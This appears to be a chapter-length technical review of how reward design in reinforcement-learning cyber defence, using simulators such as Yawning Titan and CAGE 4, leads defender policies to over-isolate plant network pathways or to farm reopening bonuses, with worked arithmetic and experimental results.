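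McFadden and colleagues warn that rewards fitting the same description, such as "rewards for attack detection with penalties for false positives", can produce very different behaviour. Ten of the 66 papers they reviewed did not fully specify the reward.

The documentation can also be incomplete. Rice and colleagues found that CAGE 4 deducts one point each time a defender orders a machine restored from a clean copy, a penalty missing from the published reward tables. It made up 41.4% of KEEP's total loss. A threshold calculated from those tables would therefore be wrong. The simulator deducts the point even when it discards the order because the defender is still busy. When Rice and colleagues turned off a check that stops another defender, H-MARL, from issuing such orders, H-MARL's score fell by 146 points although every action it carried out stayed the same.

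A threshold of 29% is a fault only when the true gains and losses justify a higher one; for a dangerous process, the right threshold may be far lower. Suppose a correct block saves 5, but a wrong one loses 8 because it interrupts production. The true threshold is then 8/13, or about 62%. At a belief of 45%, a block has an expected value of +1.15 under the faulty reward, but its true expected value is −2.15. The policy over-isolates at every belief between 29% and 62%.

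### When one penalty outweighs everything else

A designer who wants to prevent a disaster may give it an enormous penalty. The current version of NetForge RL charges 10,000 for a destroyed PLC. Assume that a wrong block costs 2, and let b be the probability that leaving the pathway open would lead to the PLC's destruction. Blocking is worthwhile when

10,000b > 2(1 − b), or equivalently b > 2/10,002,

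which is about 0.02%, or one chance in 5,000.

This threshold is correct if destroying the PLC does 5,000 times as much harm as a wrong block. If a wrong block costs a plant 1,000, the PLC's destruction would have to cost about 5 million. That may be realistic if losing the PLC wrecks a turbine, but not if the plant can install a spare within hours. The fault arises when the designer chooses a penalty of 10,000 to mean "very bad" and does not scale the other penalties to match.

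Most detectors are also not accurate enough for a threshold this low. The detector in the one-pathway example, for instance, gives a high score in 15% of periods without an attacker. If we assume that any attacker who finds the pathway open will destroy the PLC, even a long run of low scores brings the belief down only to about 0.017%, just below the threshold. One high score raises it to 0.15%, and the pathway can then reopen only after six low scores in a row. Even with no attacker and no switching cost, the policy would keep the pathway closed at least 62% of the time. With the original 2% threshold and the same low starting belief, the policy would block only after three high scores in a row.

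A huge penalty also makes smaller ones hard to learn. Suppose one training episode in 1,000 ends with a destroyed PLC. The huge penalty alone then gives the total reward per episode a standard deviation of about 316. To estimate the average reward with a standard error of 1, precise enough to notice a difference of 2, the designer would need about 100,000 episodes. With fewer, noise may hide the penalty for a wrong block. A policy can then over-isolate even at beliefs below the reward's threshold, because it has not yet learned that those blocks reduce the reward.

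### Why harmless background events are not enough

Jankowski recognised that a defender might learn to isolate every machine to prevent a hypothetical attack. To address this, NetForge RL simulates ordinary users, whose logins and other harmless activity produce false alerts. The simulator adds an average of five such events per time step at the busiest time of day and 0.5 at quiet times. Harmless events can outnumber signs of an attack by 20 to one.

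These events are useful because the policy must sometimes impose a false quarantine to learn the penalty for it. Adding false alerts changes the belief after an alert, but it leaves the payoff threshold at 2/7 because the formula w/(g + w) contains only the reward and the penalty.

Suppose 10% of machines are compromised. The table shows how NetForge's simple payoffs would apply as false alerts make the evidence weaker:

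| How much likelier an alert is on a compromised machine | Belief after an alert | Best action at a 2/7 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 69% | Isolate |
| 4 times | 31% | Isolate |
| 2 times | 18% | Leave connected |

In the middle row, the extra noise makes most isolations wrong, but isolating still increases the policy's expected reward. In the last row, the noise is high enough that the policy no longer responds to a single alert, even a real one.

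More noise in the alerts can cause the over-isolation it is meant to prevent. If 30% of machines are compromised and the alerts become useless, the estimated probability of compromise stays at 30% for every machine. This is above the threshold of 2/7, so under these payoffs the policy should isolate the whole network. The designer can change that threshold only by changing the payoffs. If isolation carries no penalty, no amount of noise creates an incentive to keep healthy machines connected.

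### Is the reward to blame?

The case for treating over-isolation as a reward fault has three premises:

1. Training moves a policy towards the behaviour that earns the most reward.
2. Under some rewards, that behaviour includes blocks that raise the true cost.
3. Better training does not correct this, because it brings the policy closer to the behaviour that the reward favours.

If all three premises hold, the designer has to change the reward to remove the over-isolation. The arithmetic above supports the second premise and, with it, the third. The first is less certain, because training can fail.

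Experimental evidence suggests that the reward strongly influences a defender's behaviour even when the simulator stays the same. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) compared five reward functions in a simple network simulator, with 25 trained defenders for each. In 100-step episodes, defenders restored a machine at every step under two of the rewards, but only about 68 times under a third. In a second simulator, the average number of times they restored users' machines ranged from about 7 to 63, depending on the reward. These experiments measured how often defenders restored machines, not how often they closed pathways, but both are disruptive actions that a policy can overuse.

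*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, April 2026) also treats reward misalignment as a serious risk. The guidance draws on a workshop with 25 specialists from universities, companies and government. It warns that a misaligned reward can lead a policy to score well without defending the network properly, and that a reward can accidentally give the same value to very different situations, such as restoring a user's computer and restoring an operational server.

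The same mistake could affect pathways. Suppose closing the production-records pathway does the plant 1 unit of harm and prevents 3 units of expected attack damage, while closing the login pathway does 20 units of harm and prevents 4. If the reward subtracts 1 for either closure, closing the login pathway scores 3 and closing the records pathway scores only 2. The policy would therefore close the login pathway first, leaving the plant 16 units worse off.

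Hicks and colleagues advise designers to justify each reward by the purpose of the defence, which they describe as keeping a system running for its users while its machines stay uncompromised. They generally prefer sparse rewards, which score only a few important outcomes, because detailed rewards can introduce arbitrary trade-offs. In a quarantine, however, a sparse reward that scored only successful attacks would make permanent blocking optimal, so the reward must also score loss of service.

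They also recommend measuring what a policy does on the network as well as its average reward, because average reward can't be used to detect over-isolation that the reward itself caused. For a firewall, these measurements would include how long each pathway stayed closed and how much the closure harmed the plant.

The main objection is that poor detectors and unrealistic simulators cause over-isolation, and this is often true. Hicks and colleagues warn that a policy trained without simulated users may defend a network while seriously disrupting normal traffic. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* also shows that small simulator details matter. With the reward unchanged, having the defender move before the attacker raised the average number of network scans from 0.36 to 12.24 per episode.

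*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes two such problems on a realistic test network. Blocking a machine also stopped its monitoring software from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening there. The researchers also thought their defenders were stopping the automated attacker, when the attacker was actually doing nothing. They discovered this only when a defender that also did nothing performed well in testing.

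A simulator can cause over-isolation even if the reward matches the true costs, because attacks may be far more common in training than at the plant. Suppose the right blocking threshold is 10% and the detector is the one from the one-pathway example. If attackers are present in 20% of training periods, a high score raises the probability that one is present to 50%, and the policy correctly learns to block. At a plant where attackers are present in 1% of periods, the same score raises the probability to only 3.9%, but the policy will still block. The designer should correct the training data in this case, not the reward.

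With a weak detector, even the best policy may have to close a pathway often, and this is not over-isolation. A better detector would help the plant, but a higher penalty for blocking would only expose it to more attacks.

Better detection can also hide a fault in the reward. If a detector always knew whether a machine was compromised, NetForge's rewards of 5 and −2 would cause no wrong isolations, because the estimated probability of compromise would always be 0% or 100%. They become harmful when the evidence is uncertain. But even with a perfect detector, a policy would have no incentive to reopen a pathway if the reward didn't penalize keeping it closed.

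The reply to the objection therefore only partly succeeds. The reward is clearly at fault when its best policy over-isolates in a realistic simulator, given the evidence a real defender would have. A designer can check this by calculating the best policy exactly for a small model with one pathway. If that policy blocks too much, the reward needs to change. If it behaves well but the trained policy does not, the designer should examine the training. If both behave well in the simulator but the trained policy over-isolates at the plant, the likely cause is a difference between the simulator and the plant, such as how often attacks occur or how the detector responds to ordinary traffic.

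## Rewards for restoring connectivity

A reward function can set a sensible penalty for starting a quarantine and still give the policy no incentive to end it. The reward values published for Yawning Titan, a general cyber-defence simulator from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), have this fault. The simulator does not include industrial equipment and represents a network as machines joined by links, along which an attacker spreads. The defender can isolate a machine, which disables all its connections, and can later reconnect it.

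Andrew, Spillard and colleagues introduced Yawning Titan in *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (2022). They penalised defensive actions to avoid trivial solutions such as disconnecting every machine, though they note that disconnecting every machine is sometimes the best option on a hostile network.

### Ten points to isolate, nothing to reconnect

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, list part of the reward from Yawning Titan's code repository. These are the values that matter most here:

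| Action or condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | −10 |
| Reconnect a machine | 0 |
| Do nothing | +0.5 |
| Scan the network | 0 |
| More than 30% of machines compromised | −1 per compromised machine |

Suppose a defender has isolated a healthy machine and 90 steps remain. It has already lost 10 points and cannot recover them. It will earn 45 points if it does nothing for the rest of the episode, but only 44.5 if it reconnects the machine and then does nothing, minus any harm the attacker does through the restored links. With these values, reconnecting always earns less than doing nothing, even when the defender is certain that the attacker has gone.

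The same 10 points can deter a needed block. If isolating one machine would keep a second one clean for eight steps, it would save at most 8 points. The defender would give up 10.5 points to do it, including the half point it could have earned by doing nothing. It would therefore leave the machine connected, even if a brief isolation would do the organisation almost no harm.

Bates and colleagues call the values arbitrary and say they lack clear justification. Neither their experiments nor those in *Less is more?* (2025) included isolation, so their finding that simple rewards train better defenders than detailed ones is little evidence about reconnection.

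### What the table leaves out

Bates and colleagues note that the full reward has more terms than they show, and one of the omitted terms changes the result. *Defending the unknown* (Acuto, Maskell and D., 2023) reports that the defender receives 5 points for reconnecting if this reduces the number of isolated machines. Reconnecting then earns 4.5 points more than doing nothing.

This bonus is hard to exploit because a defender loses reward by repeatedly isolating and reconnecting a machine. Each cycle earns −10 + 5 = −5, while doing nothing for the same two steps earns +1.

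The bonus gives the defender little reason to hurry, however. It is worth 5 points whether the machine has been isolated for one step or for 90. If later rewards count in full, the best plan is to stay isolated until the last step and collect the 5 points then, with only one step of exposure. Discounting changes this slightly. With a discount factor of γ, putting off the reconnection by one step loses 4.5 × (1 − γ) and avoids one step of exposure. Acuto and colleagues trained defenders at two discount factors, for which the loss would be:

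- 0.045 points per step at γ = 0.99
- 1.125 points per step at γ = 0.75

The defender should reconnect at once only if the expected harm per step is below that figure. A setting that designers usually choose to keep training stable therefore changes the incentive to reconnect by a factor of 25.

Acuto and colleagues also describe a penalty for doing nothing while many machines are infected, and a final reward of 100 for winning or −100 for losing. The final reward could easily outweigh the bonus. Ignoring discounting, winning earns 200 points more than losing, so if a reconnection raises the chance of losing by 2.25 percentage points, the expected loss cancels the 4.5-point gain.

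Those final rewards are optional. In Dstl's *Source code for yawning_titan.game_modes.components.rewards*, the rewards for losing and for surviving to the last step both default to 0. The code offers four built-in reward functions and lets users write their own, so two papers can report results "on Yawning Titan" while giving their defenders quite different incentives to reconnect.

### Three remedies on one example

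The following example returns to a single pathway and uses invented numbers. An alarm goes off at the start of a 100-step episode. The estimated probability that an attacker is present is 5% for the first ten steps and 0.5% for the other 90. As before, the plant loses 2 per step when the pathway is closed, and 100 per step when it is open and an attacker is present. The expected loss from leaving the pathway open is therefore 5 per step for the first ten steps and 0.5 per step afterwards, so the best policy is to block it for ten steps and then reopen it.

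The basic reward is −1 for each block and −100 for each step in which an attacker uses the open pathway. It has no term for closed time. The designer considers three additions:

- **Closed-time charge:** −2 for every step in which the pathway is closed
- **Reopening bonus:** +3 each time the policy reopens the pathway
- **Potential-based shaping:** −3 when the pathway closes and +3 when it reopens, with a final adjustment at the end of the episode

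The table gives the expected total for five ways of behaving. The true cost leaves out any disruption from switching.

| Behaviour | True cost | Basic reward | With charge | With bonus | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never block | 95 | −95 | −95 | −95 | −98 |
| Block, reopen at step 11 | 65 | −46 | −66 | −43 | −49 |
| Block, reopen at step 100 | 198.5 | −1.5 | −199.5 | +1.5 | −4.5 |
| Block, never reopen | 200 | −1 | −201 | −1 | −4 |
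| Block, then alternate from step 11 | 131 | −68 | −176 | +67 | −71 |

Under the basic reward, blocking and never reopening scores highest of these behaviours, though it is the worst for the plant. Blocking forever still scores highest if the penalty for a block is raised to as much as 95, and above that, never blocking does. No penalty makes blocking and then reopening score highest, because the penalty applies when the policy blocks, whether or not it later reopens.

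Penalizing the policy for each step it keeps the connection closed produces the right behaviour. The designer has some room for error, because any penalty between 0.5 and 4.9 per step would give the same result here. Below 0.5, the policy keeps the connection closed because the penalty is smaller than the expected harm from opening it. Above 4.9, the policy does not block the connection even during the alarm. A real plant would need a penalty that follows its own cost curve instead of a flat rate.

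The reopening bonus makes the problem worse. At +3, it is too small to offset the penalty for 89 more steps of exposure, so a policy that reopens only once scores highest by waiting until step 100. Increasing the bonus to 50 would make prompt reopening score higher than never reopening (+4 against −1), but waiting until the last step would score higher still, at 48.5.

A policy can also collect the bonus repeatedly by blocking and reopening the connection. Each block scores −1 and each reopening scores +3, so a two-step cycle gains 2 points. After the alarm, an expected exposure penalty of 0.5 per cycle reduces the gain to 1.5. Over the episode, the policy imposes 45 blocks, 44 of them with no new evidence of an attack, and earns the highest score in the table. An engineer who looked only at the average reward or the number of successful reopenings would think that training had gone very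 well.

Farming stops if the penalty for each block is at least as large as the bonus, as in Yawning Titan. The designer could also pay the bonus only once per incident, but would then have to define when one incident ends and another begins. Neither fix removes the incentive to delay.

A time limit on isolation is a cruder alternative that needs no reward. In the experiments by Andrew and colleagues, an isolation lasts for a number of time steps. A limit prevents an endless quarantine, but it applies regardless of what the defender has learned in the meantime.

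### Why shaping cannot be farmed

Potential-based shaping subtracts 3 points when the policy closes the pathway and returns them when the policy reopens it, so repeating the cycle earns no extra reward.

More generally, the designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which gives every state a number. At each step the policy receives an additional reward of

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

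In the example, Φ is 3 when the pathway is open and 0 when it is closed. Without discounting (γ = 1), the additional rewards over T steps are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. If the policy returns to its starting state, these two also cancel and the cycle earns exactly zero.

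The result still holds under discounting because the formula includes γ. At γ = 0.99, closing the pathway for one step and then reopening it gives rewards of −3 and +2.97, which total −0.0597 after the second is discounted. Leaving the pathway open for the same two steps gives −0.03 twice, which has the same discounted total, so the policy gains nothing by closing and reopening the pathway.

In the table, the designer sets Φ to zero when the episode ends, so every behaviour scores exactly 3 points less than under the basic reward. Without that adjustment, a policy that ended with the pathway closed would score 3 points less than one that ended with it open, so it would reopen the pathway at step 100 to recover those points.

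Shaping subtracts the same amount from every behaviour, so it cannot repair a reward that favours the wrong one, and blocking forever remains the best choice in the shaping column. Shaping is useful only when added to a reward that already favours the right behaviour, such as the one with the closed-time charge, where it can make learning faster. Reopening at step 11 improves the reward by a net 1.5 per step for the rest of the episode, but training may take a long time to link those small gains to the action that produced them. A reward at the moment of reopening makes that link easier to learn.

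Mern and colleagues used shaping for this reason in the long episodes of their simulated industrial network. They based it on changes in the number of compromised workstations and servers, and left it out when they scored the finished policy. Their printed formula, γ × [Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)], differs slightly from the exact one because γ multiplies both terms. If Φ is negative for a compromised machine, their discount factor of 0.9995 adds a penalty of 0.05% of that machine's weight for each hour it stays compromised. This is probably too small to matter, but copying the formula with γ = 0.9 would raise the penalty to 10%.

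### Choosing a potential when the attacker is hidden

The potential in the example depends only on whether the pathway is open, so reopening adds the same 3 points at a belief of 50% as at 0.5%. These points do not change the final total, but they do not help the policy with the hard part, which is recognising when it is safe to reopen.

A better potential would be high for an open pathway with no attacker and low for an open pathway with one. Like Mern and colleagues' potential, it requires knowing where the attacker is, but a defender on a live network can only estimate this. Bates and colleagues say it "remains an open question" whether anyone can construct a suitable potential for cyber defence under partial observability.

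The terms cancel for any sequence of numbers, including beliefs and anomaly scores, so the algebra does not seem to be the obstacle. Suppose Φ is the negative of the anomaly score, and a block lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1. Without discounting, the policy gains 0.8, then loses it if the score returns to 0.9 when the pathway reopens. If the pathway stays closed, the policy loses the gain at the end of the episode. It is therefore much safer to use the score as a potential than as the reward, where it would be dangerous.

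Even so, a poor potential can slow training. This one immediately rewards every block and penalizes every reopening, so the policy would probably first learn to keep connections closed. It would correct this only after enough training to account for rewards across the whole episode, and training often stops sooner.

### A charge that depends on who needs the pathway

CAGE Challenge 4, the company-network simulator introduced earlier, instead penalizes closed time only when it stops simulated users from doing their work. The penalty grows as more users need the blocked connection.

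The scenario is military. Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, describe two fictitious nations, one of which tries to disrupt the server that handles the other's mission. There are four networks:

- Two deployed networks, A and B, each with a restricted zone and an operational zone
- A headquarters network with public, administrative and office zones
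- A contractor's network, where the attacker starts and which nobody defends

The simulator has five defenders, one for each zone of the deployed networks and one for the whole headquarters. Each zone has one to six servers and three to ten user machines. A defender can inspect machines, remove an intruder, restore a machine or set up a decoy. It can also block or allow traffic between zones, which makes the simulator one of the closest published counterparts to a firewall quarantine, although it has no physical process behind the firewall.

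A simulated user on each machine either works locally or tries to reach a service, sometimes in another zone. The defenders lose points whenever the user fails, whether an attacker or a defender caused the failure, much as in the simulated ship described earlier. The defenders therefore have a reason to allow blocked traffic again even without a bonus, because doing so stops the failed requests and their penalties.

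The penalties depend on the phase of the mission. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, explain that the phases also change which zones should be able to communicate:

| Phase | Connections | Penalty for failed work |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Follow the rules for the planning phase | No mission is active, so no mission increase applies |
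| Mission A | Some operational zones are isolated and restricted zones have limited connectivity | Higher in the zones critical to mission A |
| Mission B | The same kinds of limit apply, with different constraints | Higher in the zones critical to mission B |

Invented numbers show how much this can change the cost of one block. Suppose a defender blocks the same link for ten steps in three different situations:

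| Situation | Requests per step | Penalty per failed request | Cost of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mission plan has already closed the link, and users do not try to use it | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Planning | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| An active mission depends on the link | 2 | 10 | 200 |

If the penalty for an attacker on the open link is 100 per step, the minimum believed probability of an attacker that justifies blocking is zero in the first situation, 2% in the second and 20% in the third. A policy that blocks when this probability reaches 5% is right during planning but over-isolates during the mission.

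That comparison holds the attacker's damage constant, which may be wrong because the higher penalty also applies when the attacker causes the failure. If the attacker does harm mainly by stopping users from working, the damage would rise tenfold too, and the threshold would stay at 2%. During a mission or a critical production run, blocking unnecessarily and failing to block an attack are both more harmful. This gives the defender a reason to gather better evidence, but only sometimes a reason to be slower to block.

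A block that carried no penalty in one phase can incur a large one as soon as the next begins. Actions in CAGE 4 take time, and a defender has to finish one before it starts another, so a policy that reopens connections only after being penalized will be late. The policy needs the current phase as an input and has to plan for the change. A plant could similarly give its policy the production schedule, including planned maintenance and the hours when a supplier is due to connect.

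A penalty for failed requests misses some harm. Staff who know that a connection is down may stop trying to use it, which would lower the penalty without reducing the loss. A closed maintenance pathway may also produce no failed requests for weeks, until a controller breaks down and the supplier cannot help. Adding a small penalty for the time a connection stays closed would be safer for a plant.

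CAGE Challenge's official tutorial, *Control Traffic*, calls blocking "a risky move for blue", the defending side, because of the penalties from users. It adds that the attacker can still infect a blocked zone if a user there clicks on a phishing email, though this is rare. According to Hemberg and colleagues, the attacker also always keeps a foothold in the contractor's network. A defender that waited for proof that the attacker had gone would therefore never reopen the link to that network. Instead, it has to weigh users' need for the link against the remaining risk.

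### A closed pathway provides little evidence

Even a well-designed reward does not indicate when a pathway has become safe. An open pathway's traffic provides continuing evidence, but a closed pathway carries no traffic, so the policy cannot distinguish an attacker who has left from one who is waiting.

Learning theorists call this one-sided feedback. David Helmbold, Nicholas Littlestone and Philip Long studied it as "apple tasting", in which a taster can find out whether an apple is bad only by biting it, and so learns nothing about the apples discarded untasted. Similarly, a bank never discovers whether the people it refused loans would have repaid them.

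One-sided feedback makes over-isolation more persistent than the opposite mistake. Suppose a policy blocks a pathway whenever it estimates that a certain kind of alarm is more than 2% likely to be real. If it wrongly estimates 0.1%, it leaves the pathway open, attackers get through, and the operators discover the error. With a mistaken estimate of 5%, it blocks every time and no attack occurs. The operators would see the same result if the blocks were stopping real attacks, so the estimate stays at 5% unless someone investigates the alarms.

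Correcting the mistake may not take much evidence. If the 5% estimate comes from 20 past alarms, one of them real, 31 more harmless alarms would bring it below 2%. But the policy will never collect those 31 cases by itself, because it closes the pathway each time.

Training in a simulator avoids part of the problem, because random exploration makes the policy reopen pathways it would otherwise keep closed, and it can learn that doing so is often harmless. Once the policy runs in a plant, it has the same problem as any other defender: it gets no feedback on whether a closed pathway could have been safely reopened. Retraining it on the plant's own records could make the problem worse, because they include the results of reopening only for the times when the pathway was actually reopened.

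The office-side detector already described provides evidence that does not depend on the pathway, and staff can also examine the machine that set off the alarm. Yawning Titan's defender can scan the network, giving up only the half point it would have earned by doing nothing. A policy will use such actions only if the designer includes them and the reward makes the information worth having.

### Reopening in stages

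A defender can also obtain evidence by reopening part of the pathway. For the remote-maintenance pathway, which runs through a broker in the buffer zone, the stages might be:

| Stage | What the supplier can do | What the defender can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sign in to the broker, which passes nothing to the plant | Whether the account signs in from the usual place and at the usual time |
| 2 | View screens without changing anything | Whether the supplier looks at the equipment under repair or explores the network |
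| 3 | Change one PLC while an operator watches | Whether the commands match the job |
| 4 | Work normally | Whether normal traffic has resumed |

Each stage gives an attacker a little more to gain and the defender a little more to observe.

Suppose the pathway is closed, 50 steps remain, and the defender believes there is a 3% chance that an attacker is present. Assume also that an attacker would be present for all 50 steps or none of them. Opening the pathway fully would carry an expected penalty of 0.03 × 100 × 50 = 150, while keeping it closed would carry a penalty of 2 × 50 = 100. If those were the only choices, the defender should keep it closed.

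The defender can now run a three-step trial before deciding whether to open the pathway fully. During the trial, an attacker could do only 10 units of damage per step, but the plant loses as much as it would under full closure. The detector from the earlier one-pathway example gives a high score in 60% of steps with an attacker and 15% without. If all three scores are low, the defender's estimated probability of an attacker falls to 0.3% and the defender opens the pathway fully. If any score is high, the estimate stays above 2% and the defender closes the pathway for the remaining 47 steps.

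Three low scores in a row have a 61% chance without an attacker and a 6% chance with one. The expected cost has three parts:

- **The trial:** 6 for closure and 0.9 for exposure
- **An attacker who passes the trial:** 0.03 × 0.064 × 100 × 47 = 9.0
- **Closure after a high score:** 0.40 × 2 × 47 = 37.8

The total penalty is about 54, about 46 less than the penalty for staying closed. The defender accepts 0.9 of additional risk during the trial to get this reduction.

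A policy with a short planning horizon, such as one that optimizes a single step at a time, will not run the trial, because a trial step has an expected penalty of 2.3 and a closed step has a penalty of 2. The trial's benefit comes in later steps, when the pathway can safely be open.

The reward function should also give credit for partial reopening. The penalty for time spent closed can fall at each stage as the plant regains the connections it needs, so the policy benefits from moving forward and has no incentive to go back without evidence of a threat. A bonus for each stage would create more opportunities for reward farming, since the policy could collect it repeatedly by moving back and forth between two stages and never open fully. Shaping with a potential that rises from stage to stage would avoid this, because the rewards for moving forward and back would cancel.

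Staged reopening works only if an attacker behaves differently from a legitimate user during the trial. If the attacker stays quiet for three steps and causes damage only once the pathway is fully open, low scores are equally likely with and without an attacker. The defender then learns nothing from the trial, and the expected cost rises from 54 to about 129, which is worse than staying closed. An attacker who knew the schedule could do this. Varying the length of each stage would make it harder, and so would evidence the attacker can't hide by staying quiet, such as the results of inspecting the supplier's computer before the last stage.

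## What experiments show about wrongful containment

No known study measures over-isolation at the firewall between a plant and its offices. The closest experiments measure related outcomes, such as how often a defender restored a machine or contained the wrong one. Bates and colleagues tested how rewards change a defender's behaviour, *OpenSec* tested language models, and Lee and colleagues measured disruption in two simulated company networks. Ghanem (2026), in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, simulated a small factory but counted false alarms rather than wrongful blocks.

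| Study | What it can stand in for | What it cannot stand in for |
|---|---|---|
| Bates and colleagues | How a reward changes the use of a disruptive action | A block that lasts until the policy lifts it |
| *OpenSec* | How often a defender contains the wrong target during an attack | Wrongful blocks on days without an attack |
| Lee and colleagues | Disruption to office users | Lost production |
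| Ghanem | False alarms in an industrial network | The number and length of wrongful blocks |

None of these results can be converted into hours of lost production. SANS, a security training organisation, warns that aggressive containment or indiscriminate isolation can halt an industrial process or make it unsafe. Most simulators cannot show these effects. *BALLAST* (2026), which proposes a defence for industrial control systems, criticises learned defences that treat the plant as "an abstract data source" and leave out its inertia and hard limits.

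### False alarms in a simulated factory

Ghanem's factory has 74 networked devices, including 12 PLCs, and a gateway for suppliers' remote access. The simulated attacker steals an engineer's password, opens a remote session and tries to reprogram a PLC. The learned policy can respond by recording remote sessions, asking for a second login check or tightening a conduit, which is a controlled route between network zones. A separate safety layer checks every action the policy proposes, and blocking a critical flow requires human approval.

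| Defence | Attacks that reached the process | Average minutes to containment | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controls | 24.7% | 310 | 9 |
| Existing controls plus extra monitoring | 13.1% | 220 | 13 |
| Responses triggered by fixed thresholds | 7.1% | 145 | 22 |
| Learned policy | 3.3% | 90 | 11 |

In 1,000 simulated attacks, the learned policy let fewer through than the fixed thresholds did and raised half as many false alarms. A false alarm in this study is a harmless event sent to an analyst, which takes up the analyst's time but doesn't require closing a pathway. A policy could therefore tighten a conduit needlessly and repeatedly without changing the false-alarm count. The study's "burden index" also leaves out production, combining only analyst workload, storage, computing and network delay.

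The reward also includes a penalty for changing the defences, to discourage excessive adaptation. If returning to normal counts as a change, the penalty also discourages reopening connections.

Other industrial studies have the same gap. Le and Stadler report the total cost of defending their water tanks without separating needless resets from useful ones. *Reinforcement learning in action* (2026) trained defenders in an industrial-style emulation and reports that they learned effective, well-timed actions against attacks, but this result does not cover days without attacks. Babar, Halabi and Zulkernine published a hierarchical learning method for industrial systems in January 2026. Le and Stadler class it among the methods that have no formal model of the system, and object that without one nobody can assess how close the learned strategy is to the best one. This is a serious limitation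 for studying over-isolation, which is defined by comparing a policy with the best possible one.

### Five rewards and the number of restores

Bates and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether a reward changes how freely a defender uses a disruptive action, in this case restoring a machine. None of their defenders could isolate a machine.

Bates and colleagues used Yawning Titan to simulate networks of 2 to 50 machines joined in a line. The attacker attacked in 90% of steps and always succeeded. The defender could scan the network, restore a machine or, in the larger set of experiments, place a decoy. The researchers trained 25 defenders for each combination of reward and setting, then tested each defender in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

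The researchers needed a score that did not depend on any of the rewards, so they counted compromised machines both during and at the end of each step and used the larger count. Most simulators check only at the end of a step, so they miss a machine that the attacker compromises and the defender restores within that step.

| Reward | What it pays at each step | Average compromised machines |
|---|---|---|
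| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every machine is compromised | 10.29 |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | 2.00 |
| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 |
| Complex dense negative | The same, with −0.5 for a restore, −0.25 for a decoy and −0.1 for doing nothing | 6.21 or 7.63 |

The last row has two figures because the paper's overall average does not match the average of its results by network size. With either figure, the two reward designs that give credit for a clean network produced the best defenders.

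The sparse positive reward did not always produce restrained defenders. When the attacker moved first in each step, defenders trained on this reward restored a machine in all 100 steps of an episode. The attacker was idle in about ten steps, and the restores in those steps were probably unnecessary. The defender could not tell which ten, because the simulator reports the network's condition only at the end of a step. Restoring every time was therefore reasonable unless a restore does nearly as much harm as a compromised machine.

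The two dense rewards give the cleanest evidence about penalties, since they differ only in what they charge for actions:

| Who moves first | Restores without charges | Restores with charges | Compromised machines without charges | Compromised machines with charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 88.4 | 81.3 | 4.13 | 5.65 |
| Defender | 59.8 | 41.1 | 2.98 | 3.99 |
| Random order | 89.4 | 80.7 | 11.75 | 13.24 |

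With the penalties, defenders restored machines 8% to 31% less often, used more decoys and lost more machines to the attacker. These changes partly reflect poor training, not just a trade-off between disruption and security. When the attacker moves first, a defender that restored on every step would finish each step with a clean network and lose only 0.5 × 100 = 50 points, for a score of −50. The trained defenders averaged −658, so they would have scored far higher by restoring more often.

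The results were different in the second simulator, MiniCAGE, which models a company network with 13 machines in three subnets, for users, enterprise servers and operations. The attacker tries to disrupt a server in the operational subnet. The standard reward subtracts 1 for each restore and 10 when the attacker disrupts that server, with smaller penalties for compromised machines. The sparse positive reward adds 1 for each step in which no machine is compromised and the attacker is still confined to the user subnet.

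| Average per 100-step episode | Standard reward | Sparse positive reward |
|---|---|---|
| All restores | 85.6 | 66.3 |
| Restores of user machines | 16.3 | 62.9 |
| Restores of enterprise machines | 57.4 | 3.0 |
| Restores of the operational server | 11.9 | 0.4 |
| Removals of an attacker's processes | 3.3 | 15.4 |
| Times the attacker disrupted the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 |

The standard reward penalises restores, yet defenders trained with it made 29% more of them, and 19 times as many on enterprise machines. Bates and colleagues suggest that the penalty sizes explain this. A compromised user machine incurs a penalty of 0.1 per step, so the penalty of 1 for restoring it is worthwhile only if the machine then stays clean for more than ten steps. For a compromised enterprise machine, the penalty is 1 per step. The defender therefore tends to leave the attacker on the user machines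 and keep restoring the enterprise machines, which the attacker can continue to attack from the user machines.

A firewall policy could go wrong in a similar way. If its reward includes too small a penalty for an intruder in the buffer zone, the policy might leave the intruder there and repeatedly close the pathway into the plant, which the plant needs most.

However, defenders trained with the sparse reward let the attacker disrupt the operational server about nine times as often as those trained with the standard reward. In the worst 5% of cases, an average of 3.11 machines were compromised under the sparse reward, compared with 2.02 under the standard reward. The standard reward led to 19 more restores per episode and 0.25 fewer disruptions of the server. If all restores do equal harm, the extra restores are worthwhile when one disruption does more harm than about 77 restores. A disruption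 could quite possibly do that much harm in a plant, where the equivalent server might control a reactor. This calculation leaves out the harm from the attacker's greater access to enterprise machines under the standard reward.

The MiniCAGE comparison also cannot show that the penalty for restores caused the extra restores, because the two rewards differ in almost every other respect. In Yawning Titan, where the comparison was better controlled, the penalties were associated with fewer restores. Together, the results from the two simulators show that a penalty's effect depends on the other penalties and on the defender's alternatives. Bates and colleagues do not report how many restored machines were already clean, so their counts include both wrongful and justified restores.

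### Language models that contain too much

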